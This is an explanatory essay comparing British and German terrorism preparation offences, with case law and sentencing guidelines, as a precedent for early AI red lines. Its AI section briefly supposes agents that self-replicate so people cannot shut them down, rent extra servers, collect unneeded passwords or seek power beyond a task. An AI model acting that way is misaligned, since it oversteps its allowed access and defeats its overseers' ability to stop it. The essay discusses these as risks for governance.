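# Counterterrorism preparation offences as a precedent for early AI red lines

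## What the law punishes before harm, and what an AI red line is

A preparation offence is the crime of getting ready to do harm, with the purpose of doing it, before any attempt begins. Legislators have used such offences sparingly, and criminal law mostly applies only once someone has caused harm or come close to causing it. Terrorism is a prominent exception. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 and section 89a of the German Criminal Code both make it a serious crime to prepare for an attack that may still be months away. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question of timing. Some researchers and policymakers want fixed limits, called red lines, that would stop an AI system before it does damage.

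Section 5 filled a gap in older law, and the gap is easiest to see by following one person through it.

### One plot and the older tests

Suppose a man called Marsh decides in January to kill a minister because he wants to force the government to drop a policy. He never tells anyone about his plan. In February he fills a notebook with the minister's engagements and a sketch of a conference centre. In March he buys a large kitchen knife. In April he takes a train to the conference, slips into the building without permission and waits in a lavatory near the stage. When the minister walks past, he runs at her with the knife.

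Inchoate offences let prosecutors charge someone even though the intended harm has not happened. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Attempt is conduct that comes close enough to committing one, though legal systems differ on how close is enough. English law has a stricter test than the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for US states, which requires only a "substantial step" towards the crime.

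| Stage | Conspiracy, if a friend has agreed to the killing | Attempt in English law | Attempt under the Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides (January) | Yes | No | No |
| Writes notes (February) | Yes | No | Very unlikely |
| Buys the knife (March) | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Travels and lies in wait (April) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, once he is in the building |
| Attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

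Conspiracy comes earliest because the agreement is the whole crime. Under the *Criminal Law Act 1977*, a person is guilty if they agree with anyone else on a course of conduct that, carried out as they intend, will involve an offence by at least one of them. *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009), a report by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of two people who agree to kill a third. They are guilty of conspiracy to murder even if he dies of natural causes before they start. The report also quotes a senior judge, Lord Griffiths, who said that waiting for some overt act would defeat "the preventative purpose of the crime". If a friend had agreed to Marsh's plan in January, the police could have arrested them both that evening. But Marsh acts alone, so conspiracy never applies to him.

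A person can commit an attempt alone, but in England the offence starts late. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an intent to commit the offence and an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it. Parliament left the courts to work out where mere preparation stops. The judge rules on whether the conduct could count as an attempt, and the jury then decides whether it did. The Law Commission thought it clear enough that someone who buys a knife, meaning to store it for some days and then kill with it, has not attempted murder. By the same reasoning, the conduct in March is not an attempt.

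April is a harder case, and the courts have been more lenient than a layman might expect. In *Regina v Gulliver*, usually cited as *Gullefer*, a man who had bet £18 on a greyhound climbed onto the track fence and waved his arms to distract the dogs, hoping that the stewards would declare the race void and the bookmaker would have to return his stake. The Court of Appeal held that this was not attempted theft, because an attempt begins only when a person "embarks on the crime proper". In *Regina v Campbell (Tony)*, a would-be robber rode his motorcycle to a spot near a post office, got off and walked towards the door. The court held that this too was mere preparation, because he had not reached the place where he could carry out the robbery.

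The case closest to Marsh's is *Geddes*, from 1996. A man got into a school with a large knife, rope and masking tape and took up a position in a lavatory. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal accepted that his intention was clear but quashed the conviction because he had got ready but had not yet tried to commit the offence. The Law Commission considered this plainly wrong. It pointed out that, on the same reasoning, a man who creeps up behind someone and takes his hands out of his pockets to strangle them is not guilty of attempted murder if a police officer grabs his hands in time. In 2007 the Commission had proposed splitting the offence into attempt proper and "criminal preparation", which would cover people who had started to carry out a plan without reaching its last act. Most of those it consulted disagreed. The government accepted the final recommendations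 of the Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* project but will not implement them, so the 1981 wording stands and it is still unclear which acts it covers.

The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland considered a real lone plot in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011), under a statute with the same wording. In November 2006 Stone carried home-made bombs, knives, an axe and an imitation gun into Parliament Buildings at Stormont. He meant to kill the politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness in the debating chamber, some 40 metres beyond the entrance steps. Security guards overpowered him in the entrance, after he had lit the fuse on a bag meant as a diversion. His defence at trial was that it was all performance art. The court held that lighting the fuse was part of carrying out the plan, and so enough for attempted murder. It expressly declined to say whether anything he did earlier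 would have been enough. Stone had told the police that he would appreciate a charge of conspiracy to murder, but he also insisted that he alone was responsible, and conspiracy requires at least two people.

The Model Penal Code allows a conviction for attempt at an earlier stage. Under section 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, a person commits an attempt by taking a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose. If it does, a judge may not reject as legally insufficient certain kinds of conduct, such as lying in wait, following the intended victim, scouting the place, entering a building unlawfully, or possessing materials that can serve no lawful purpose of the owner in the circumstances. Marsh's conduct in the lavatory fits several of these examples. His purchase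 in March probably fits none, since people buy kitchen knives to cook with, but possessing a home-made bomb would fit the last.

The textbook section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the test treats someone who acts with such a purpose as dangerous enough to justify intervention, even when the crime is not yet close. Purpose without conduct is still not enough. The official commentary on Hawaii's version, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt*, disclaims any concern with "thought or disposition alone". The Code also gives a defence to a defendant who completely and voluntarily gives up the plan, though not if he stopped because he noticed the police or preferred to wait for a better day. A provision like this matters more the earlier the line is drawn, because an earlier line will catch more people who would have stopped on their own.

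### Why the lone planner fell through

Under English law, then, Marsh could spend January to March, and quite possibly most of April, without committing conspiracy or attempt. Jonathan Hall (2025), the lawyer who independently reviews the UK's terrorism legislation, described what this meant in practice in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*. If the police raided a house and found careful handwritten plans for a massacre that the writer had shown to nobody, then outside terrorism law they would have no charge to bring for the planning. That was the position in March 2025, when Hall recommended a new offence to cover it.

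The explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* state that conspiracy and attempt also require a specific crime. If a person is determined to commit an act of terrorism but has not decided which one, a prosecutor cannot name a crime that the person has agreed to commit or attempted.

The gap was only partial, since Stone's convictions included possessing explosives with intent to endanger life, and the law controls firearms tightly. Since 2000 it has also been a crime in the UK to possess any article for a purpose connected with terrorism. But most weapons are not firearms or bombs, and Hall notes that keeping these other weapons at home is not an offence, with limited exceptions.

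Parliament could have closed the gap by making it an offence to prepare for any crime, but the Law Commission rejected that idea. It accepted that specific kinds of preparation could justifiably be criminal where the context made this necessary, and Parliament has generally taken that approach. For example, Parliament responded to *Geddes* with a narrow offence of trespassing with intent to commit a sexual offence. For terrorism, it enacted section 5, which covers preparation by one person acting alone.

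### What counts as terrorism

Section 5 reaches only those who are preparing for terrorism, so its scope depends on the definition in section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which opens the part of the Act headed *Part I Introductory* (2000). The definition has three limbs, and a plot must normally satisfy all of them:

- **Seriousness.** Someone uses or threatens action that involves serious violence or serious damage to property, endangers another person's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or aims at serious disruption of an electronic system.
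- **Audience.** The action or threat is meant to sway a government, or a body that governments have set up between them, such as the UN, or else to intimidate the public or some part of it.
- **Cause.** Its purpose is to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

If the action involves firearms or explosives, the prosecution does not have to prove the audience limb. Parliament made this exception to be sure of covering assassinations, though Hall finds it hard to justify. The government that the limb refers to can be any government in the world.

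Hall says that without the cause limb, the definition could apply to extortion rackets and football hooliganism. The limb also meant that the Southport murders of July 2024 were not acts of terrorism in law, which prompted his review. Axel Rudakubana, who committed them, received a 52-year sentence, but the judge had to accept that there was no evidence of a political, religious, racial or ideological purpose.

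Marsh qualifies because he wants to change a policy. If he wanted to kill the minister because she had once sacked him, the notebook, knife and train ticket would be the same, but section 5 would not apply. The prosecution therefore has to prove both that he meant to carry out the attack and that he meant it to serve a cause. Hall regards the need to prove terrorism as "some sort of safeguard" against overly broad criminal liability. But Victoria Tecca, writing for the campaign group Liberty in *What would a good definition of terrorism look like* (2026), counts the definition among the failings of counterterrorism law. She writes that a one-size-fits-all definition governs hundreds of powers and offences.

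### AI agents and red lines

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using software tools to do things like run code, search the web, send email or spend money, often with nobody watching each step. A red line is a limit on AI that should trigger a fixed response, such as a halt, when it is crossed. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, stresses the prohibition more than the response. It describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on uses and behaviours too dangerous or unethical to permit.

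A limit on use restricts what people may do with an AI system, even if the system can do more. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans public social scoring, the use of AI to rate citizens on their conduct. Such limits work much like ordinary criminal law, with penalties after a breach.

A behavioural red line restricts what the AI system itself does, no matter who asks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of an agent that must not spy through webcams even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. For such red lines, the group expects regulators to rely partly on design requirements that developers must meet before release, because a penalty afterwards may come too late.

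A capability threshold depends on what a system can do. For example, a rule might bar developers from releasing, without proven safeguards, a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. At the Seoul AI summit, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds of this general kind. A model can cross such a threshold in a laboratory test even if it has harmed nobody and nobody has asked it to. Capability thresholds are therefore a poor match for preparation offences, which require both conduct and purpose, and behavioural red lines are a closer one.

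AI red lines can also apply early or late. A ban on breaking into computer systems applies at the point of harm, or very near it. A ban on self-replication, another of the World Economic Forum group's examples, applies earlier in the chain of events that leads to harm. A second copy of a program injures no one, but it may leave people unable to shut the system down. A stricter rule might halt an agent when it rents extra servers or collects passwords that its task does not require.

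The same group would like a red line to be clear, and its violation to be a severe and obviously unacceptable harm. Early steps rarely fit that description. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* encounters this problem with "power-seeking", since an agent may gather more computing power to finish a harmless job for its user. Similarly, Marsh's knife in March was a kitchen knife. How early can a red line be set before it stops harmless conduct too often, or stops conduct for the wrong reasons?

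## The British offence of preparing terrorist acts

Marsh would be guilty under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 in February, because by then he has decided to kill the minister for a political cause and has started a notebook of her engagements. A person commits the offence if he intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to assist another to commit them, and engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". Marsh falls outside the section only in January, when he has made up his mind but done nothing about it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

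The government drafted the Act after the London bombings of July 2005, and section 5 came into force on 13 April 2006. As an example of the gap section 5 was meant to fill, the official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* describe a person who possesses items that could be used for terrorism, "even if not immediately", and who has the necessary intention. Lowe is a retired police officer who now researches terrorism law. In *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*, Lowe (2021) values the offence because it lets investigators arrest a suspect who is still getting ready, which serves their main aim of preventing the attack.

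The wording of section 5 goes well beyond that gap. In the Court of Appeal's *Kahar & Ors, R v* (2016), a defence barrister argued that prosecutors should consider other available charges before turning to section 5, since Parliament had created it to extend the existing law, not replace it. The court rejected this argument, holding that whatever Parliament's purpose may have been, the section's ordinary language is wide enough to cover conduct that prosecutors might otherwise charge as conspiracy or even attempt, and that the choice of charge is generally theirs. The offence therefore covers everything from Marsh's notebook to a bomb that fails to go off.

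### What counts as conduct, and what the prosecution must prove

Almost any conduct, however ordinary, can count as preparation. Brusthom Ziamani, one of the offenders in *Kahar*, was 19 when police stopped him in London in August 2014 with a hammer, a 12-inch knife and an Islamic flag in his rucksack. At his trial the prosecution relied on six kinds of preparatory conduct. These included researching how to reach paradise and "making peace with X", a former girlfriend whom he had once threatened, as well as more obvious preparations such as looking up military bases and arming himself. He had told her that he did not want any hatred between them if he left this world, and the prosecution treated this as settling his affairs before an attack.

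Other charges are similar. In 2013 four men pleaded guilty to a section 5 charge whose particulars included taking part in physical training and "purchasing survival equipment" (Wilkie, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Wilkie*). In 2018 a jury convicted Safaa Boular on a charge whose list of preparations begins with conducting a relationship (Crimeline, 2019). Safiyya Shaikh, who planned to bomb St Paul's Cathedral, stayed at a nearby hotel and took photographs and video of the building (Lowe), as thousands of tourists do every year.

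The conduct element requires that the person did more than make a decision, and that what he did was a preparation for the act he intended. Whether it was a preparation also depends on his intention. Nobody could tell from watching Shaikh with her camera that she was preparing anything. Taking the pictures was preparation because of how she meant to use them. So in most cases, once the prosecution has proved the intention, it can satisfy the conduct element with almost any evidence of activity.

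Intention must therefore separate the guilty from everyone else, and its requirements are stricter. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to commit terrorism or to assist it, and the definition of terrorism adds requirements on seriousness, audience and cause. Carelessness about whether one is helping a terrorist is not enough. Parliament chose a looser test in section 2 of the same Act, on spreading terrorist publications, which also covers people who are reckless about the effect.

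However, the intention can relate to a particular act, a type of act, or terrorism in general. In *Kahar* the Court of Appeal called this a specific intent that may nevertheless be general in nature. If Marsh had resolved to kill a member of the government but had not yet chosen which one, his notebook would still be enough.

The offence also covers people who intend to assist an attack but would never carry one out themselves. Boular's mother, Mina Dich, pleaded guilty to assisting her other daughter, Rizlaine, who was preparing an attack in the UK with knives or other weapons. The court in *Kahar* noted that someone who assists can be as guilty as the person assisted, or more so, for example when a mastermind sends others to kill.

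### Iqbal and Iqbal

*Iqbal and Iqbal* (2010) shows that even feeble preparation can lead to a conviction. Abbas Iqbal, from Blackburn, filmed himself and his brother Ilyas in camouflage, crawling through a local park in daylight with what looked like a rifle. A voice on the film introduced them as "The Blackburn Resistance". According to The Independent's *The Blackburn Resistance is futile*, police found the video when they arrested Abbas at Manchester Airport in August 2008, and later found air rifles, machetes, a sword, a crossbow and handwritten notes on "Attack planning" at the family home. Abbas told the jury that the film was a bit of fun in honour of Arnold Schwarzenegger's *Predator*. The prosecutor conceded that it looked comical but said that the brothers were "intoxicated" by terrorism and meant the film to radicalise people abroad.

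The jury convicted Abbas of preparing for acts of terrorism and of disseminating terrorist publications. It convicted Ilyas only of possessing a document likely to be useful to a terrorist, and it cleared a third man of preparation. The judge told Abbas that he was "obviously more taken with the vanity than the reality". The Independent's *Jihadi terror obsession led to pair's conviction* reported that the judge sentenced Abbas to one year for the preparation, to run alongside two years for the publications. Abbas had already spent longer than that in custody awaiting trial, so he was released.

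The brothers' appeal established that section 5 covers preparation in the UK for acts of terrorism abroad, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, *R v (1) Abbas Niazi Iqbal (2) Ilyas Niazi Iqbal* (2010). This matters because the foreign governments that the definition of terrorism protects include dictatorships. When two men who had trained with an armed group fighting President Assad asked for shorter sentences on the ground that they were on the right side, the Court of Appeal refused to weigh the cause. *Kahar* confirmed that a just or noble cause is irrelevant to sentence. Judges would otherwise have to rank the parties to foreign civil wars, and the government's lawyer added that a terrorist group might treat its place in such a ranking as an incentive.

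### How courts grade the sentence

Section 5 is broad enough to cover both a fantasist and a man on his way to kill. The difference does not affect guilt, so the sentencing judge has to account for it. Until 2016 the Court of Appeal had declined to give sentencing ranges because the conduct varied so much. It gave them that year in *Kahar*, where it heard six cases together.

Mohammed Kahar was a 37-year-old chef from Sunderland with a wife and five children. Over about 15 months he exchanged messages with people he believed were in Islamic State or on their way to join it, asked about routes and border crossings, downloaded a guide on what to pack, and telephoned a travel agent about visas for Turkey, but he never bought a ticket. He once put off the journey because his wife was pregnant, and he sought advice on whether a man in debt should leave the country. The trial judge thought he would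 have become one more fighter in Syria, though she also told him, "Possibly you would have got cold feet at the border." She sentenced him to five years in total for this and nine other offences, which included urging relatives to join or support Islamic State.

The Attorney General referred Kahar's sentence to the Court of Appeal as too lenient, and the court agreed that the total was too low. But it cut the term for preparation from five years to four because that conduct was near the bottom of the scale of seriousness. It then added an equal, consecutive term for his attempts to persuade others, bringing the total to eight years.

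The court's scale had six levels, based on the offender's culpability and the harm the act might have caused to its immediate victims and the wider public. Culpability depended mainly on how close the offender had come to carrying out the act, including how committed he was to it. For the top level, which covered steps amounting to attempted multiple murder or something near it, the court set life imprisonment with a minimum term of 30 to 40 years or more. The bottom level, from 21 months to five years, was for people like Kahar who never set out or were unlikely to get far. Ziamani fell in the second level. He meant to kill only one person, but the trial judge had found that he would have done it "within hours at most". The appeal court still took three years off his custodial term because of his youth, leaving 19 years and a further five on extended licence.

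Incompetence counted in offenders' favour, but they still went to prison. The court placed two incompetent offenders in the fifth level. One, a man with mental health problems, had done his best to make a bomb but had the wrong grade of ingredients and no detonator. He had received seven years. The other, a "Walter Mitty character", had received four and a half years after being caught boarding a flight to Islamabad with equipment and £9,000 in cash, although it was unclear exactly where he was going or what he would do there.

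A guideline from the Sentencing Council, which issues sentencing guidance for England and Wales, has since replaced these levels. It applies to adults sentenced on or after 27 April 2018. It arranges the same two factors in a grid. The judge finds the row for harm and the column for culpability, then starts from the sentence in that cell. The columns also depend on a person's role in a group. The version below is for someone who leads a plot or acts alone.

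| Harm risked | Preparations complete or nearly so | Advanced | Not far advanced | Very limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths, very likely | Life, minimum 35 years | Life, minimum 25 years | Life, minimum 15 years | 15 years |
| Several deaths, less likely; or any death, very likely | Life, minimum 25 years | Life, minimum 15 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| Any death, less likely; serious damage to property; other cases | 16 years | 12 years | 8 years | 4 years |

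Marsh's sentence for the notebook in February would probably start at four or eight years, depending on how viable the court thought his plan was. His sentence for the wait in the lavatory would probably start at life with a minimum of 25 years, though on the reasoning in *Geddes* that wait might not even be an attempt. Under section 5, closeness to the crime mostly determines the length of the sentence, whereas in the law of attempt it determines guilt.

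The guideline is harsher than *Kahar* for the least serious offences. The lowest range in its sentencing table is three to six years, whereas the lowest level in *Kahar* began at 21 months. The Council intended this increase. When the draft appeared, the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) noted that the Council regarded low-level assistance, and plans with little chance of success, as more serious than courts had previously thought. A one-year sentence like Abbas Iqbal's would be hard to reach today.

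Two further rules apply when a supposed accomplice is really an undercover officer, which means the attack could never have succeeded. The judge assesses culpability as if the officer were a genuine conspirator. When assessing harm, the judge also ignores the officer's involvement to place the case in the grid, then makes a usually small adjustment within the range. Shaikh, whom undercover officers had befriended, pleaded guilty and received a life sentence with a minimum of 14 years.

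Section 5 has no equivalent of the Model Penal Code's defence for someone who voluntarily gives up the plan. A person who takes one preparatory step with the necessary intention has committed the offence, and abandoning the plan later does not undo it. The guideline does tell judges to consider a larger reduction for someone who stopped voluntarily at an early stage, possibly to below the range in the relevant cell of the sentencing table. Shaikh told the police that she had had doubts but did not know how to stop, and the judge counted this in her favour.

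At the other end of the scale, Walid Saadaoui and Amar Hussein plotted to attack the Jewish community in Greater Manchester. Saadaoui was convicted under the same section as Abbas Iqbal. The CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, said it had proved the plotters' intention through evidence of planning, coordination and communication. Sims, in the magazine *Security Matters*, reported life sentences with minimum terms of 37 and 26 years.

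### Offences that need less proof of purpose

Prosecutors who cannot prove an intention have other options, including sections 57 and 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which are older than section 5 and concern what a person possesses. Lee's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, examines both sections as "pre-inchoate" offences, meaning terrorism offences that apply even earlier than preparation.

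Section 57 makes it a crime to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that the possession is for a purpose connected with terrorism. The accused has a defence if his purpose was not connected with terrorism. Under another section of the Act, he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, even though section 57 appears to require him to prove it. The prosecution must then disprove his account beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence at the time of *Kahar* was 15 years.

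The phrase "connected with" is vague, and in *Zafar* (2008) the prosecution read it broadly. The defendants had ideological propaganda on discs and hard drives, along with messages that the prosecution said showed a plan to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan. A jury convicted them. According to the New Law Journal's *R v Zafar and others, R v K* (2008), the prosecution argued that a connection between the material and the journey to Pakistan was enough. Lord Phillips, the Lord Chief Justice, disagreed. People keep books and computer files without meaning to do anything with them. There had to be a direct connection between the object and an act of terrorism, so he read the section as if it required a reasonable suspicion that the person "intends it to be used" for terrorism.

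The jury had not been clearly told that it must find that the defendants intended to use the literature to incite one another to fight, and the court allowed their appeals. In remarks quoted by the New Law Journal, Lord Phillips said the prosecution had tried to use section 57 "for a purpose for which it was not intended". Applying the section to bomb ingredients would not have raised this difficulty. Section 5 was better suited to the plan to train and fight, since it covers almost any conduct but requires the prosecution to prove the plan.

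Section 58 requires even less. As first enacted, before Parliament widened it in 2019, it applied to anyone who collected, recorded or possessed information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone carrying out or preparing a terrorist attack. It required no suspicion about the person's purpose. The accused had a defence of reasonable excuse, with the same lighter burden of proof, and the maximum sentence was 10 years.

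Here the courts limited the kind of information the offence covers. The Court of Appeal's *K v R* (2008), decided on the same day as *Zafar*, concerned a man charged over an al-Qaeda training manual and two texts on jihad and the Islamic state. The judges asked the prosecutor whether a London street atlas could fall within the section if its owner meant to give it to a terrorist who needed directions. It could on the prosecutor's argument, which the court rejected. The information must be likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist, so propaganda does not qualify, and the prosecution may not use outside evidence to bring an innocuous document within the section. Under section 5, by contrast, buying the atlas could be the conduct required for the offence.

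In *K*, the court also read "reasonable excuse" generously, so that any purpose other than terrorism would qualify, even a criminal one. Solicitors Journal's *Being unreasonable* gave the example of a man who has gelignite and plans of the Bank of England and says he only wants to rob it. He would have had a defence to the terrorism charge, though not to an ordinary criminal charge.

That reading lasted about a year. G, a young prisoner, had collected bomb diagrams and notes on explosives, and had drawn accurate maps of an army centre in Chesterfield. He told police that he left them in his cell for staff to find because he wanted to "wind them up". A psychiatrist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and concluded that G was reacting to whispering outside his door, which was probably a hallucination. Prosecutors charged him under both section 5 and section 58. The Court of Appeal's *G v R* (2008)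 records that they accepted his illness and his explanation were relevant to the section 5 charge, because a jury might conclude that he never intended any terrorism. They said the explanation was no defence to the section 58 charge. The Court of Appeal was bound by *K*, or at least unwilling to depart from it, and sided with G.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision in *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009). The Law Lords heard G's case with that of J, who had several hundred hours of recordings and thousands of pages of documents, some with an express terrorist purpose. They held that section 58 does not require the prosecution to show that a person collected information for terrorism. J then pleaded guilty to four offences, according to the barristers' chambers 5KBW. The Law Lords also considered that no jury could find G's wish to annoy prison officers a reasonable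 excuse, so a judge should not let a jury consider it.

The Court of Appeal spelled out the consequences the following year in *AY, R. v* (2010). The prosecution must prove that the accused had the document, knew that he had it and knew the nature of its contents, and that it was of practical use to a terrorist in particular and not to people generally. If the accused offers an excuse, the prosecution can show that it is false, or that it is true but not reasonable. Either way, it need not prove his real purpose in having the document. The court gave the examples of a research student writing on guerrilla warfare, a bomb disposal expert, and a railway passenger who finds the papers on a train and is taking them to the police. In cases that fall between these and G's, the jury decides what is reasonable on the facts.

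### One purchase, three buyers

Suppose three men each order a crossbow and an old army manual on improvised explosives from the same dealer. The first collects military equipment. The second tells friends in a private chat group that he is going to shoot a soldier for the cause, but he only wants to impress them. The third intends to shoot a soldier, hoping to force the government to bring troops home.

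The plotter commits the section 5 offence when he orders the crossbow. The prosecution must prove that he meant to use serious violence to sway the government and advance a political cause. It does not have to show which soldier he would have shot, or when, or that he had learned to use the crossbow. Without evidence of his intent, however, it can show only that he bought a crossbow, as the collector did.

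The collector would have no case to answer under section 5, because he was not preparing for anything. He should not be liable under section 57 either, since a crossbow in a cabinet of similar objects gives no reasonable suspicion of terrorism. But he knowingly owns a manual that would be of practical use to a bomber, so under section 58 he is guilty unless he has a reasonable excuse, even though he is harmless. A judge would probably have to let the jury decide whether collecting is a reasonable excuse, and most juries would presumably sympathise.

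The boaster's case is the difficult one. Under section 5, the prosecution would show the jury his messages, and the jury must acquit him if it thinks he may have been showing off. Ziamani gave much the same explanation for his Facebook posts, but his jury did not believe him. Another jury convicted Abbas Iqbal, whom the judge then described as more interested in vanity. Under section 57, the messages would provide the reasonable suspicion, but once the boaster had given evidence that it was all talk, the prosecution would have to disprove it, so the jury would face nearly the same question. Under section 58, it hardly matters whether the jury believes him. If wanting to annoy prison officers is no excuse for keeping bomb-making instructions, wanting to impress friends is unlikely to be one either. He could go to prison for having the manual even if everyone in court accepted that he would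 never have hurt anybody.

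## The German offence of preparing a serious act of violence

In Germany, Marsh could fill his notebook in February without committing a preparation offence. Section 89a of the German Criminal Code applies only to the kinds of preparation it lists, and taking notes on a minister's engagements is not one of them. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, tried to limit which conduct the offence covers, whereas section 5 relies mainly on intention to limit its scope.

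Germany created the offence in 2009 to fill much the same gap as in Britain. German law already punished membership of a terrorist organisation and agreements to commit a serious crime. But a person acting alone was liable for a planned attack only once he attempted it, which juris' *Criminal Code*, the official English translation, defines as taking "a direct and immediate step" towards the offence. The 2009 bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, cited suspected terrorists who had learned to handle weapons and explosives outside Europe and then returned. If such a person belonged to no organisation and had no accomplice, prosecutors had to wait until he was about to strike.

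The offence was originally called "preparing a serious violent offence endangering the state". The planned act had to be murder, manslaughter, kidnapping for extortion or hostage-taking. The offender also had to intend the act to harm the existence or security of a state or an international organisation, or to undermine the constitutional principles of the Federal Republic, and the act had to be capable of doing so.

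That second requirement decided the case of a woman who took her two daughters to Syria and became the second wife of a member of Jabhat al-Nusra, an armed Islamist group. Zaunseder and Heblik describe the case in *The Constitutionality of §89a IIa of the German Criminal Code*. The family moved house several times to get away from the fighting. Her husband taught her to use a Kalashnikov, machine pistols and hand grenades so that she could defend the family, and she was ready to kill if attackers came. Weapons training is on the list, but in October 2015 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that this was not enough, because she meant to protect her own life and not to attack the Syrian state.

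### The list since April 2026

The Bundestag has since rewritten most of section 89a. A 2017 EU directive on combating terrorism required member states to punish a common set of terrorist offences by September 2018, and in 2023 the European Commission complained that Germany had not fully complied. The Bundesregierung responded with a bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2025), to address the complaints it considered reasonable. The final text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2026), took effect on 2 April 2026.

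The offence is now called preparing a terrorist offence. The four original crimes have become a long list that includes dangerous assault, arson, computer sabotage and some weapons offences. The planned act must be meant to do at least one of three things: seriously intimidate the population, unlawfully coerce a public authority or international organisation by force or the threat of it, or destroy or seriously damage the basic structures of a state or such an organisation. It must also be capable of seriously harming a state or an international organisation. Unlike the British definition, this one does not require the act to be meant to advance a cause. It could therefore cover a man who wanted to terrify the public for no political reason, if his planned attack was grave enough.

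Subsection 2 lists the five ways of preparing that count. Translated and slightly shortened, they are:

1. Giving or receiving instruction in making or handling weapons, explosives, radioactive materials, poisons or special devices needed for the act, or in other skills that serve one of the crimes in the catalogue.
2. Making, obtaining, transporting, keeping or handing over such items, or dangerous tools that the person intends to use in the terrorist offence; also, doing research towards nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
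3. Obtaining or keeping objects or materials that are essential for making such weapons, substances or devices.
4. Leaving Germany to commit or take part in a terrorist offence, to give or receive such instruction, or to join or support a terrorist organisation.
5. Entering Germany for any of those purposes.

Germany added dangerous tools to the list in April 2026. Recent attackers had increasingly used knives and vehicles, and the German government explained that the old list did not readily cover a knife that was not legally a weapon. Under that list, Marsh could probably have bought his kitchen knife without committing the German offence. Buying it is now a crime if he already intends to kill the minister with it. Whether a tool is dangerous depends on its intended use, so a van counts if the buyer plans to drive it into a crowd.

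This brings section 89a much closer to section 5, and on one reading takes it further, because "keeping" a dangerous tool is enough. If Marsh had owned the knife for years and made up his mind in January, he would from then on be keeping it with the required intention, even though he had only left it in the drawer. But a court might well find that he was not yet preparing anything. Section 5 avoids this difficulty because it requires some conduct in preparation as well as the decision.

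The Greens raised a broader form of this worry in the Bundestag's legal affairs committee. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), they objected that the bill tied guilt mainly to the offender's inner attitude, and that it applied at such an early stage that it belonged to the law on preventing dangers, which is a matter for the police. The Christian Democrats replied that the law may intervene earlier when the planned act is more dangerous, as long as it stays proportionate. The committee approved the bill with the votes of the governing parties.

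The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had asked whether scouting a target should be added to the list. The committee rejected this as disproportionate, because scouting looks neutral to an outside observer and the list already covered a great deal of early conduct. Safiyya Shaikh's photographs of St Paul's Cathedral would therefore not be enough for the German offence, and nor would Marsh's sketch of the conference centre. This is the clearest remaining difference between the two offences. The drawback is that a lone attacker who needs only a knife may do little besides scouting that anyone could notice.

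German law is also more lenient towards people who merely possess instructions. Under section 91, obtaining material that could serve as a guide to a terrorist offence is a crime only if the person intends to commit such an offence, and the maximum sentence is three years. The collector and the boaster who each bought a manual on improvised explosives would not be guilty under section 91, whereas in Britain both would need a reasonable excuse.

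The penalty for preparation is six months to ten years in prison, whereas section 5 allows life. Courts convicted only about six people a year under section 89a between 2017 and 2021. The German government calculated that those sent to prison served 1,175 days on average, a little over three years.

### The student and the pipe bomb

The main judgment on section 89a concerned a mechanical engineering student, identified only as K. *The Constitutionality of § 89a of the German Criminal Code (StGB)*, by Ohnesorge, Wilkes and colleagues, sets out the facts. K was born in Afghanistan and became a German citizen in 2009. He came to feel that the Western media were branding all Muslims as terrorists, and he wanted revenge. In the summer of 2010, aged 24, he read an article on making a pipe bomb in *Inspire*, a jihadist magazine.

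In January 2011 he rented a room and began buying materials, including metal pipes, fireworks, alarm clocks and nearly 200 boxes of matches. In February he successfully tested some of the explosive mixture. On 13 February he accidentally caused an explosion that burned his face and arms, and the police questioned him in hospital. They were watching him after his release, but he managed to fly to Pakistan. They arrested him when he returned in December 2012.

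The Regional Court in Frankfurt sentenced K to three years for preparing a serious violent offence and negligently causing an explosion. He appealed, arguing that section 89a was unconstitutional. The Federal Court of Justice ruled on 8 May 2014 (3 StR 243/13). It could have referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court if it had thought the section invalid, but it interpreted the section itself.

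One objection was that the offence was too vague. The German constitution allows punishment only if a law defined the crime before the act, and the terms about endangering a state are not very precise. The court answered that the legislature had borrowed them from an older statute that judges had already interpreted, and that the list of preparatory acts made the boundary clearer. It saw no difficulty in applying the list to everyday items such as alarm clocks and mobile phones. According to Ohnesorge and colleagues, such items count if the collected objects together make an effective weapon.

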